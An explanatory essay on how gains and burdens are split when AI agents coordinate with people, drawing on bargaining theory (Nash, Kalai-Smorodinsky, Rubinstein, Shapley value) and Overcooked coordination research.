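# Who captures the gains when AI agents coordinate better than humans do

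## What a joint score shows and what it hides

Human–AI coordination is the study of people and AI agents whose results depend on each other's choices, such as a cook and a software partner in a simulated kitchen, drivers and automated cars at a junction, or a buyer and an AI agent negotiating for the seller. Researchers usually report how well the group did as a single number, or *joint score*. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game that many researchers use as a test, the joint score is the reward for soups served. In traffic research, it is often average travel time. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) object that leading methods for human–AI teamwork rely on task performance alone, regardless of what the two partners did to produce it.

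A joint score is reasonable to report, since a pair that serves twice as many soups has got better at serving soup. But that doesn't mean both members are better off, and checking whether they are requires a few more quantities. The *surplus* is what the parties gain together compared with not cooperating. The *split* is how the surplus is divided among them. A *baseline* is the outcome against which a party measures its own gain or loss, and most disputes about who won are about the baseline. *Burden* is the effort, waiting, adapting or checking that a party bears and the joint score leaves out.

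The last term is the *principal*, the person or firm an AI agent acts for. Whatever the agent gains belongs to its principal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates the "vertical" problem of getting an agent to serve its principal from the "horizontal" problem of cooperation among principals who want different things. How the gains are split is a horizontal question. The vertical problem still affects how gains are counted, because a principal can't write down everything it wants, so its agent may collect points that the principal doesn't much value. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the instructions that designers give an agent to an incomplete contract.

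### One example, counted several ways

Two people do a task together and earn 5 points each. Then an AI agent takes the second person's place. The remaining person now earns 4 points and the agent's principal earns 10. The joint score has risen 40 percent, from 10 to 14, but the remaining person's score has fallen 20 percent.

Who gains depends on the agent's principal, the party it acts for. If the second person sent the agent in her place, she went from 5 points to 10. If a firm owns the agent and used it to replace her, she went from 5 to nothing, and the new joint score no longer includes her. Counting her zero, the total still rises by 4 points, but the two people have lost 6 between them and the firm has gained 10.

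Suppose that the remaining person and the principal could each have earned 3 points alone. The surplus from working together is 14 − 6 = 8 points, of which the person gets 1 and the principal 7. The person ends up with 4 points, which is one more than they would earn alone but one fewer than they earned in the old partnership. They will probably accept the arrangement, since 4 is more than 3. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a general argument on this kind of gap: bargaining guarantees a party no more than it would get if the bargaining failed, and that can be less than it had before the AI arrived. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

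The principal could make up for the loss by handing over 1 point, leaving 5 and 9. This would be a *Pareto improvement* over the old partnership for whoever held the two seats, meaning that at least one of them is better off and neither is worse off. The joint score is 14 with or without the transfer.

The person can also lose out while their points stay the same. For example, they might score 5 points with either partner but walk 60 steps with a human and 90 with the agent, because the agent always takes the shortest route and the person has to walk around it. Each point then takes the person 18 steps instead of 12, but a record of points doesn't show the extra walking.

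| | Person's points | Other side's points | Joint score | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Person and agent | 4 | 10 | 14 | 60 |
| The principal pays the person 1 point | 5 | 9 | 14 | 60 |
| Same payment, more walking | 5 | 9 | 14 | 90 |

The more effort each step takes, the worse the last row is for the person. If the effort of a step is equivalent to losing *c* points, the extra walking takes away 30*c* points. At *c* = 1/30, this loss exactly cancels the payment, leaving the person as well off as in the second row. A designer who never thinks about *c* has in effect set it to zero. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot whose planner makes the choice explicit. When the planner divides the steps of a job between the robot and a person, it weighs the person's effort against the robot's by a fixed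 ratio, the "human-effort factor".

Both kinds of loss, in points and in burden, occur outside toy examples. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of traffic in Ingolstadt in which travel times improved by 0.5 percent on average, while those of human drivers got 1.66 percent worse. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that bonuses for workers who used AI advice improved the human–AI team's performance, but also significantly increased the workers' cognitive load and lowered the rate at which they completed tasks.

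### Shared rewards and mixed motives

The rules of the game determine which of these losses are possible. In a *common-payoff game* all players receive the same reward. Biswas and colleagues write this as *R* = *R*₁ = *R*₂, where *R* is the reward for the task and the subscripts mark the two players. Neither player can take a larger share of the reward, but the work can still be divided unequally. In some *Overcooked* kitchens, one player can fetch the ingredients, cook the soup and serve it alone while the other stands idle. The team's reward can therefore stay high while a person makes up for an agent that does little. In the laboratory nobody collects the agent's reward, but in a working kitchen the owner would receive the value of the soup while the cook did the extra walking.

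In a *mixed-motive game*, the players gain by cooperating but disagree about which outcome is best, so they can differ in both the reward they get and the effort they make. Such games are common. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalog of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. In the vast majority, the players share at least some interests.

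In the Bargaining Table game, two players see disks on a nine-by-nine board, and each privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20 percent of that value. The game is mixed-motive because both players want their assignments to match, but each would rather be the one who receives the disk. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of an OpenAI open-weight model play against the recorded choices of human players. Without special instructions, the smaller model averaged 28.47 to the humans' 18.81, and the larger model averaged 28.53 to the humans' 32.03.

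The joint score rose by about 13 points, and nearly all of the gain went to the people. A principal who looked only at its own agent's earnings would have seen no difference between the two models. An agent that coordinates better can help the person it is dealing with, so the split has to be measured in each case.

### Where an advantage could come from

Game theory developed around players who can't read each other's minds or copy themselves. AI agents can do something close to both. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that such differences create new opportunities for cooperation as well as new problems. Five features could let AI agents coordinate better than people do: shared information, one controller for many agents, identical policies, patience, and the ability to commit.

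Dafoe and colleagues expect communication between machines to have higher bandwidth than communication involving people, and expect machines to respond more closely to each other's strategies. A fleet of delivery robots could pool everything its cameras see. But agents that see the same evidence tend to make the same choice, which crowds one service and leaves capacity unused elsewhere. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent requests to services that could complete at most eight of them. Giving each agent in a group a different number in its prompt produced better results than giving all nine the same number, although in two of the models the agents chose each service about equally often either way.

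A single program that directs every agent doesn't have to guess what each one will do, and it can send one left and another right. *Worse Together* (2026) compared this arrangement with giving each user a separate agent, in four environments. The separate agents often did worse. Some stopped participating or left work unfinished, and some users' requests never reached or influenced the agent that needed them. The gap varied with the model and the environment, and sometimes the separate agents did better. A single controller also makes it more important to know who the principal is, because one program decides whose request gives way.

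**Identical policies.** A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Two copies of one model have the same policy, so each can predict the other's choice from its own. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* with thirteen language models in about 53,000 plays of one-shot games without communication. They scored results on a scale where 0 is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone, and 1 is the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Copies have more trouble when they need to act differently, because nothing determines which copy should take which role. Several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently.

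In the example that Sinishaw and colleagues use to introduce the idea, two copies both choose option A and receive 3 and 2 points, where independent randomizing would have given them 1.2 each. The joint payoff rises from 2.4 to 5, a perfect score on their scale. The score would still be perfect if the 3 and the 2 were swapped, even though one principal would gain a point and the other would lose one.

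This advantage seems limited to models from the same family. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family match each other's choices more often than a mixed group does. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, paired models from different developers in a small signaling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can either switch on a light without losing points or give up 5 points to show the animal to the partner. The pair then gains 10 points if the partner guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if not. Showing the animal guarantees a net 5 points. The light works only if both players interpret it the same way, and they have had no chance to agree on its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by showing the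 animal.

Copies of the same model can overestimate how much they share. GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt said its partner was another copy of itself, the model relied on a common convention that did not exist, so it paid only about 5 percent of the time and the copies coordinated worse.

In bargaining, the party that can wait usually gets better terms. Mohseni lists patience, speed and commitment among the components of an AI's bargaining power. A person negotiating after work spends time and attention on every extra round, while an agent can keep making offers with very little burden on its principal. Hadfield and Koh connect this to an old finding that a principal often does well to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. Principals have a limited choice of temperament among human negotiators but can set an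 AI agent's preferences far more freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both principals do this, the result may be a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

Many gains depend on a promise that the other side can believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the case of a driver who would let another car into the lane if sure that it wouldn't stay there. Software can make such promises checkable because one program can read another's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if each principal submits a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, the two programs cooperate, and a principal who swaps in a different program only triggers defection. Hadfield and Koh describe this kind of commitment as unavailable to humans. A person dealing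 with two such agents can't join their arrangement on the same terms, because a person has no source code to show.

None of this shows that AI agents coordinate better in general, and the size of any advantage depends on the task. In a chip-trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of purpose-built statistical agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the best attainable surplus, while groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 54 to 69 percent. People did better in a number game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), where the members' guesses had to add up to a hidden target. When told how far off they were, small human groups needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups of agents running the same language model needed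 between 5.0 and 11.3. The models took longer because they kept changing their numbers and overshot, while some people held theirs fixed and let others adjust. These were older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the gap may since have closed.

Both experiments compared groups of people with groups of agents, so they can't show what happens to a person in a group that also contains agents, which is where the split arises. Studies of mixed groups need to establish who benefits, with the agent's share credited to a named principal; who bears the burden, in steps, waiting and corrections as well as points; and whether the agent uses its predictions of people at their expense. A *human model* is a learned or assumed rule that predicts what a person will do in each situation. An agent with a good one can have the onion ready when the cook turns around, but it can also predict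 that she will fetch the onion herself if the agent waits long enough.

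## How bargaining theory divides a surplus

An agent that waits until the cook fetches the onion herself is in effect bargaining with her. She and the kitchen's owner both want the soup made, but each does better if the other side does the fetching. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave such situations the mathematical form that most later work uses. Two parties can cooperate in several ways, and each way gives each of them some *utility*, a number for how much that party values the outcome. If they fail to agree, both end up at a baseline called the *disagreement point*. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for each such problem.

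### Four rules and their splits

Suppose a person works with an AI agent that acts for a firm. Without cooperation, both the person and the firm gain 0. If the work is organized to suit the firm, it gains 10 and the person gains nothing. A compromise gives the person 2 and the firm 7. If the work is organized to suit the person, she gains 4 and the firm gains nothing. By alternating between arrangements from day to day, they can reach any point on the lines from (0, 10) through (2, 7) to (4, 0), with the person's gain written first. These lines are the *frontier*, where neither party can gain more unless the other gains less.

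Let *g*₁ be the person's gain and *g*₂ the firm's, both measured from the disagreement point. In this example, the most each could gain is *m*₁ = 4 for the person and *m*₂ = 10 for the firm. The four best-known rules divide this surplus in four different ways.

| Rule | Agreement it selects | Person's gain | Firm's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | largest *g*₁ + *g*₂ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nash | largest *g*₁ × *g*₂ | 2 | 7 | 9 |
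| Kalai-Smorodinsky | highest point where *g*₁/*m*₁ = *g*₂/*m*₂ | 2.33 | 5.83 | 8.17 |
| Egalitarian | highest point where *g*₁ = *g*₂ | 3.11 | 3.11 | 6.22 |

A designer who trains an agent to maximize the joint score is applying the sum rule, even if no one chose it as a principle of fairness. The joint score is highest at (0, 10), where the person gets nothing. Moving along the frontier toward (2, 7) lowers the total because the firm loses 1.5 points for every point the person gains.

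Nash's rule instead picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so the rule never leaves anyone at the baseline when both could do better. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter goods without money. Bill's ball is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of their gains would leave the ball with Bill. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives it to Jack, which changes their gains from 14 and 4 to 12 and 5. The total falls from 18 to 17, but the product rises from 56 to 60.

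The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain, about 58 percent in the example. The egalitarian rule gives them equal gains, which is best for the person and produces the lowest total. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares these solutions with an equal-loss rule, under which both parties fall short of their best possible gain by the same amount. Here that amount is 2.4 points, and the split is (1.6, 7.6). The person gets almost twice as much under the egalitarian rule as under the equal-loss rule, although both sound fair.

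Most of this disagreement disappears if the firm can pay the person. Nash showed that when both parties value money equally, they should choose the arrangement with the highest total and then use a payment to equalize their profits. In the example, the firm would take its 10 points and hand over 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-loss rules would all give the same split. This is the best defense of maximizing a joint score, but it works only if somebody makes the payment, and a program that only maximizes the total does not arrange one.

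### Which rules need a common unit

All the numbers above depend on a point of utility having a definite meaning. Nash relied on a theory that derives utilities from a person's choices among gambles. Those choices don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all the numbers for a person's gains therefore doesn't change the preferences they describe.

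The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the same agreement whatever the units. Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the sum, egalitarian and equal-loss rules make sense only if one can compare utilities between the parties. For example, if we double the person's numbers, the frontier runs from (0, 10) through (4, 7) to (8, 0), and the largest total is 11, at the compromise. If we multiply the person's original numbers by 4 instead, the largest total is 16, with everything going to the person. The sum rule's choice has moved from one end of the frontier to the other, although nobody's preferences have changed.

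A joint score that counts a person's steps in points has the same problem. Money can serve as a common unit, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that splitting gains equally makes sense only if the currency has equal utility for both sides. Fifty dollars may matter much more to a person than to the firm they are bargaining with.

One way around the problem is to divide each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, then add the results. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a rule of this kind from axioms, on the grounds that only relative utility levels can be compared across individuals. The rescaled totals at the three corners of the frontier are 1, 1.2 and 1, so the rescaled sum picks the compromise at (2, 7), whereas the plain sum gave the person nothing.

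Rules that don't compare the parties' gains also have a drawback. If the person's 2 points are a week's rent and the firm's 7 points are a negligible sum in its accounts, many people would think this should affect the split, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can't take it into account. Rachmilevitch partly connects the two approaches. The result covers two-party rules that ignore units and respond smoothly to small changes in the options. Such a rule never gives a party less than the worst of the sum, egalitarian and equal-loss results exactly when it never gives a party less than the worse of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results. In the example, a rule that meets this condition gives the person between 2 and 2.33 points, a narrow range compared with the 0 to 3.11 points spanned by the four rules in the table.

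### Who gains when the options improve

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the parties don't settle for an agreement if another would make both better off.
- *Symmetry*: if their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- *Independence of units*: rescaling one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

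The example shows how the proof works. Since units don't matter, we can divide the person's gains by 2 and the firm's by 7. The compromise becomes (1, 1), and the frontier runs from (0, 1.43) through (1, 1) to (2, 0), so no agreement has a total above 2. A larger, symmetric problem would include every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. Symmetry and efficiency together require its solution to be (1, 1). The rescaled problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so its solution is the same, which is (2, 7) in the original units.

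The last axiom is the controversial one. Under it, a party's best possible gain doesn't affect the outcome unless the parties choose it, and this affects who benefits from better technology. Suppose the frontier was originally a straight line from (0, 10) to (4, 0), where the first number is the person's gain and the second is the firm's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules then both select the midpoint, (2, 5). An upgrade to the agent adds a compromise at (2, 7). Under Nash's rule, the firm's gain rises from 5 to 7 and the person's stays at 2. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both gains rise by a sixth.

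Nash's rule can even make a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose the frontier runs from (0, 10) through (3, 5) to (4, 0), with the person's gain listed first. The rule selects (3, 5). Adding an agreement at (2, 8) moves the selection to about (2.33, 7), so the person loses two-thirds of a point although no option was removed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's last axiom with *monotonicity* and obtains a different unique solution. Monotonicity rules out this kind of loss by requiring that a party shouldn't end up with less if it can now get at least as much as before at every level of the other's gain and the other's best possible gain hasn't changed. In the same example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves the person from 2.4 points to about 2.55.

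The egalitarian rule satisfies both monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it requires measuring the parties' gains in comparable units. The sum rule also requires this and still violates monotonicity. So a person working with a steadily improving agent has a reason to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule, while the agent's principal will often have a reason to prefer one of the others. Each party can cite an axiom that supports its side, so the axioms can't settle the dispute.

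### Patience

Axioms describe the agreement but not the bargaining that leads to it. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models that specify each move. In the best known, which Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The game ends when a player accepts the other's proposal. A player who rejects a proposal makes a counteroffer in the next round. Players value a payoff less the later they receive it. A player's patience, *d*, is the value today of receiving 1 point a round later, so a player with *d* = 0.9 values a dollar next round as much as 90 cents now.

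Each player should offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let *v*₁ be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and *v*₂ the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. When player 1 proposes, player 2 must get what refusing would be worth, so 1 − *v*₁ = *d*₂*v*₂. When player 2 proposes, 1 − *v*₂ = *d*₁*v*₁. Solving the two equations gives

*v*₁ = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

Suppose an agent with patience 0.99 bargains with a person with patience 0.9. If the agent proposes first, its principal gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92 percent. If the person proposes first, she gets 0.01/0.109, or about 9 percent, and the agent's principal gets 91 percent. Proposing first therefore adds less than one percentage point to the principal's share, while the agent's greater patience adds more than forty compared with the almost even split between two equally patient players.

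The players reach this split immediately, so they lose nothing to haggling and their joint score is perfect. An observer would see a quick, friendly agreement. The person accepts 8 percent because she expects to get 9 percent a round later if she refuses, and that is worth no more to her than 8 percent now.

Faster offers don't change the split much. As the time between rounds shrinks toward zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split depends only on how quickly each side's valuation falls. In the example, the agent's principal would still get about 91 percent. The principal benefits because it loses little by waiting, or because it has told the agent to bargain as if that were so. Liang and Xu found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that in negotiations between language models, the patience the prompt assigned to each agent was the strongest single influence on the split.

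The result is even more lopsided if each round costs a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Suppose 100 dollars are at stake, and each round costs the firm one cent in computing and the person one dollar in time. If the firm's agent makes the first offer, the firm gets the whole 100 dollars. If the person makes the first offer, she gets one cent. Real negotiations are rarely this extreme, since the argument requires both sides to know all the costs and reason perfectly about every future round. But it shows how a small burden per round can decide how a much larger sum is split, even if no one ends up bearing that burden.

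These models also explain when Nash's rule is a sensible prediction. Suppose the players don't mind delay, but every refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. Binmore and colleagues show that as this risk shrinks, the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution, where the disagreement point is the utilities the players would get after a collapse. If the players instead agree to avoid delay, and one is more patient than the other, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to the more patient player's gain.

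### Outside options and commitment

An outside offer gets a seller a better price only if it exceeds what she would get without it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains this with a house that its owner, Aruna, values at £50,000 and a buyer, Mohan, values at £70,000. If they are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. If a third party makes Aruna a fixed offer of £56,000, the price stays at £60,000, because she wouldn't carry out a threat to sell for less than Mohan is already offering. If the outside offer is £65,000, her threat to take it is credible, so Mohan has to match the offer but doesn't have to exceed it.

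Economists call this the outside option principle. An older approach treats the outside offer as the disagreement point and splits what remains, which would give Aruna £63,000 with the lower offer and £67,500 with the higher one. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested both predictions and found that the outside option principle did well in comparison. For the person who gets 8 percent of the surplus from a patient agent, an alternative worth 5 percent therefore does not raise her share, while one worth 20 percent raises it to 20 percent. The quality of her alternatives may thus help her more than skill at haggling. It is a separate question which alternative should be the baseline for judging whether the split is fair.

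The bargain also depends on what each party gets during the talks, which Muthoo calls the inside option. Aruna lives in her house until she sells it, and the more she enjoys living there, the less she needs a quick sale. A firm whose old system keeps running during the talks has a good inside option, while a worker who earns nothing until she signs a contract has a poor one.

The outside option principle depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the standard model, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep them. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant in which a player can leave as soon as the other refuses. This suits markets where traders close binding deals quickly over the telephone, and it seems to suit software that deals with many customers at once. A player can then present an offer as final, and the model has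 several equilibria, in only some of which the other side believes the threat. Competition also complicates the principle. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller facing two buyers, one of whom values the good at *h* and the other at a lower value *l*. The principle predicts a price of *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is higher, when the players are very patient. But if players can base their behavior on everything that has happened so far, any price from *h*/2 to *h* is possible.

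A party can also gain by giving up its freedom to concede. Muthoo quotes a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Management then has to choose between paying more and facing a strike. The tactic works only if the party using it would suffer for backing down. Muthoo adds that it works best for negotiators who act on someone else's behalf.

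AI agents always act on someone else's behalf. A firm can deploy an agent that has no authority to accept less than 95 percent of the surplus, and can prevent customers from reaching a human who has that authority. A customer who believes this can only take 5 percent or leave. Rubinstein's formula similarly favors the proposer when the responder can never make a counteroffer. Waiting is then worth nothing to her, so *d*₂ is 0 and the proposer's share is 1.

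Binmore and colleagues doubted that people can often make such commitments. A bargainer who says "this is my last offer" usually has good reason to make another if the other side refuses. A firm that loses enough sales can reprogram its agent too, so its commitment is only as strong as its reluctance to do so. And if both sides commit to incompatible demands, they get nothing. Binmore and colleagues also noted that economists had hardly modeled Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to establish commitments. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, report that economists have since done so. In some models, commitment is now an explicit move, and in others, one side is unsure whether the other is a bargainer who never yields.

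### Agents that bargain as one

With three or more parties, the split also depends on who can do without whom. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each player the average of what they add to the group. Imagine the players arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Each player's contribution is the amount by which the group's output rises when they arrive. For a player *i* in a group of *n*, the formula is

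φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is what a set of players *S* can produce alone, the sum runs over all sets that don't contain *i*, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the players in *S* arrive before *i*.

*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, states that the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions. It hands out everything the full group produces, gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group, and is additive, so that a player's share of two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

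Suppose a person can produce 12 by working with either of two AI agents, A and B, which act for different firms. Working with both agents still produces 12. Neither the person alone nor the agents without the person can produce anything.

| Order of arrival | Person adds | Agent A adds | Agent B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Person, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, person, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
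| B, person, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, person | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, person | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The person gets 8 and each firm gets 2. She does well because she can replace either agent with the other. Now suppose the firms have their agents bargain as one, so that she gets both or neither. There are now two players who need each other, and each gets 6. If the firms divide their 6 equally, each has gone from 2 to 3, and the person has gone from 8 to 6. The group still produces 12, so coordination between the agents has changed only how the surplus is divided.

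The effect could be larger. Binmore and colleagues analyze a game with the same structure, in which a seller has one good and two buyers value it equally. They also compute the *core*, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by making a separate deal. If firm A were to receive 2, the person and firm B could leave firm A out and share that 2. The same argument rules out any positive amount for either firm, so the only division in the core gives the person all 12. By this standard, the two firms get nothing when they compete, so anything they get by bargaining as one comes from coordinating.

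Agents can lose by joining forces. If the person needed both agents to produce anything, each of the three would add 12 when arriving last and nothing otherwise, so each would get 4. Agents that bargained as one would then receive 6 instead of 8, because merging gives up one of their two vetoes over the project. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal 2003) derives a general condition for when such a merger is profitable, which depends on how the presence of other players changes how strongly the merging players complement each other. Coordination is most worrying for people when the agents would otherwise compete to serve them.

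### What the theory assumes and what people do

Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, can compare their own desires accurately, have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. The last two assumptions fit a person and an AI agent badly. A firm's agent may have learned from thousands of earlier customers what a new customer will probably accept, while the customer knows little about the agent's instructions. When one party knows more than the other, they may also miss deals that would benefit both. In Muthoo's example, Aruna is trying to sell her house to Mohan, and only she knows whether it is sound. Since she would praise it either way, he may refuse to pay what a sound house is worth to her.

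These models also don't establish what a just agreement would be, a question Binmore and colleagues explicitly set aside. A prediction that the person will get 8 percent doesn't show that she should, and people seem to have their own views about how a surplus should be divided. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. It cites experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

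The most important departure from the theory is that people turn down unequal offers even when refusing costs them money. The simplest demonstration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people refuse small shares. The same tendency appears when players can make counteroffers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all significantly affected the outcome of games between players with unequal patience. A model of short-sighted adjustment predicted fairly well whether opening proposals would be above or below the previous period's agreement, but it could explain the size of the difference only after the experimenters added a bias toward refusing inequitable offers.

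People can profit from such refusals. If an agent makes a single offer of 8 dollars out of 100, refusing costs the person 8 dollars and the agent's principal 92. A reputation for rejecting anything below 30 dollars is enough to create the kind of commitment Schelling described. An agent that accurately predicted her behavior would offer a person with this reputation 30 dollars, while one that treated her as the theory's rational player would offer less, and its principal would get nothing when she refused.

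## Shared rewards and unequal work

Players in a common-payoff game all receive the same reward, but they can still divide the work unequally. Most experiments on this use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use this version to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

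Two chefs work in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving station. A chef can hold only one item at a time, so a soup usually takes three trips with an onion and one with a dish. When either chef serves the soup, both receive the same reward, no matter who made the trips.

The kitchen's layout determines whether one chef can leave the work to the other. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the chefs. One can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots, so both have to work. In Counter Circuit, both can reach everything by walking around a long central counter, so one chef can do the whole job, although the pair are faster if one passes onions across the counter.

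### How agents learn to cook with people

Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays a huge number of games and gradually changes its policy to earn more reward. Let *S*(*a*, *p*) be the team's expected total reward when the agent follows policy *a* and its partner follows policy *p*. The main training methods differ in which partner the agent trains with.

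In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the agent, so training maximizes *S*(*a*, *a*). The copies settle into habits that suit each other but may not suit anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found such habits among agents they had trained separately. In one corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, some agents holding an onion set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. Either habit works with a copy, but a person who goes the other way will meet the agent head-on, and one of them will have to back up.

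A second method trains the agent with varied partners. *Fictitious co-play*, a widely used version, trains several agents through self-play and saves earlier, clumsier versions of each. It then freezes this pool and trains a new agent with partners drawn from it at random, maximizing the average of *S*(*a*, *p*) over the pool. The new agent has to work out from its partner's behavior what sort of partner it has. Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and also trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when a skilled AI partner could help fill it, but went to the other pot when its partner was less skilled, to make sure of at least one soup.

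In the third method, Carroll and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate human play, then trained an agent to earn as much as possible alongside it. This maximizes *S*(*a*, *h*), where *h* is the human model, so the agent learns an approximate best response to that model. Self-play agents did significantly worse with the human model than agents trained to play with it. The difference also appeared with real people, but it was smaller.

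In all three methods, *S* contains the reward for soups and nothing else. To take the person's effort into account, a designer would have to maximize something like

*S*(*a*, *p*) − *c* × *E*(*a*, *p*),

where *E* is the number of steps the person can expect to take and *c* is again the reward that would make up for one step. Suppose two policies each lead to ten soups, but the person carries 15 of the 30 onions under one and 25 under the other. Without the second term, training has no reason to prefer the lighter load. If the heavier load leads to ten and a half soups on average, training favors it, however tired the person gets.

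Effort still matters indirectly, because a wasted step lowers *S* if it delays a soup. An agent can therefore learn not to block its partner at a busy moment. But a detour the person makes while the pot is cooking may not reduce the reward.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to modeling what people want. In one of its kitchens, chefs can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, which are farther away. Agents trained by fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless. Yu and colleagues propose *hidden-utility self-play*, which gives each practice partner a private reward for events such as picking up a tomato, so the agent learns to work with partners who have different tastes. People who played with this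 agent rated it the most helpful of the agents tested.

The agent still maximizes the reward for soups. It leaves the tomato soup alone because an onion would ruin it. If a person hates carrying onions but does so whenever the agent doesn't, the agent has no reason to do it for them.

### Counting hand-offs

Biswas and colleagues measured how much partners in these kitchens rely on each other. They describe each action by the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates. When one chef puts an onion on the counter, the other chef can pick it up there. If the other chef does so, the two actions form an *interdependence*, with the first chef as the giver and the second as the receiver.

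An interdependence is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a soup that counts toward the team's goal and the hand-off isn't circular. The giver can't later get the same onion back unchanged, and the receiver can't have held it before, so two chefs who pass an onion back and forth earn no credit for cooperation.

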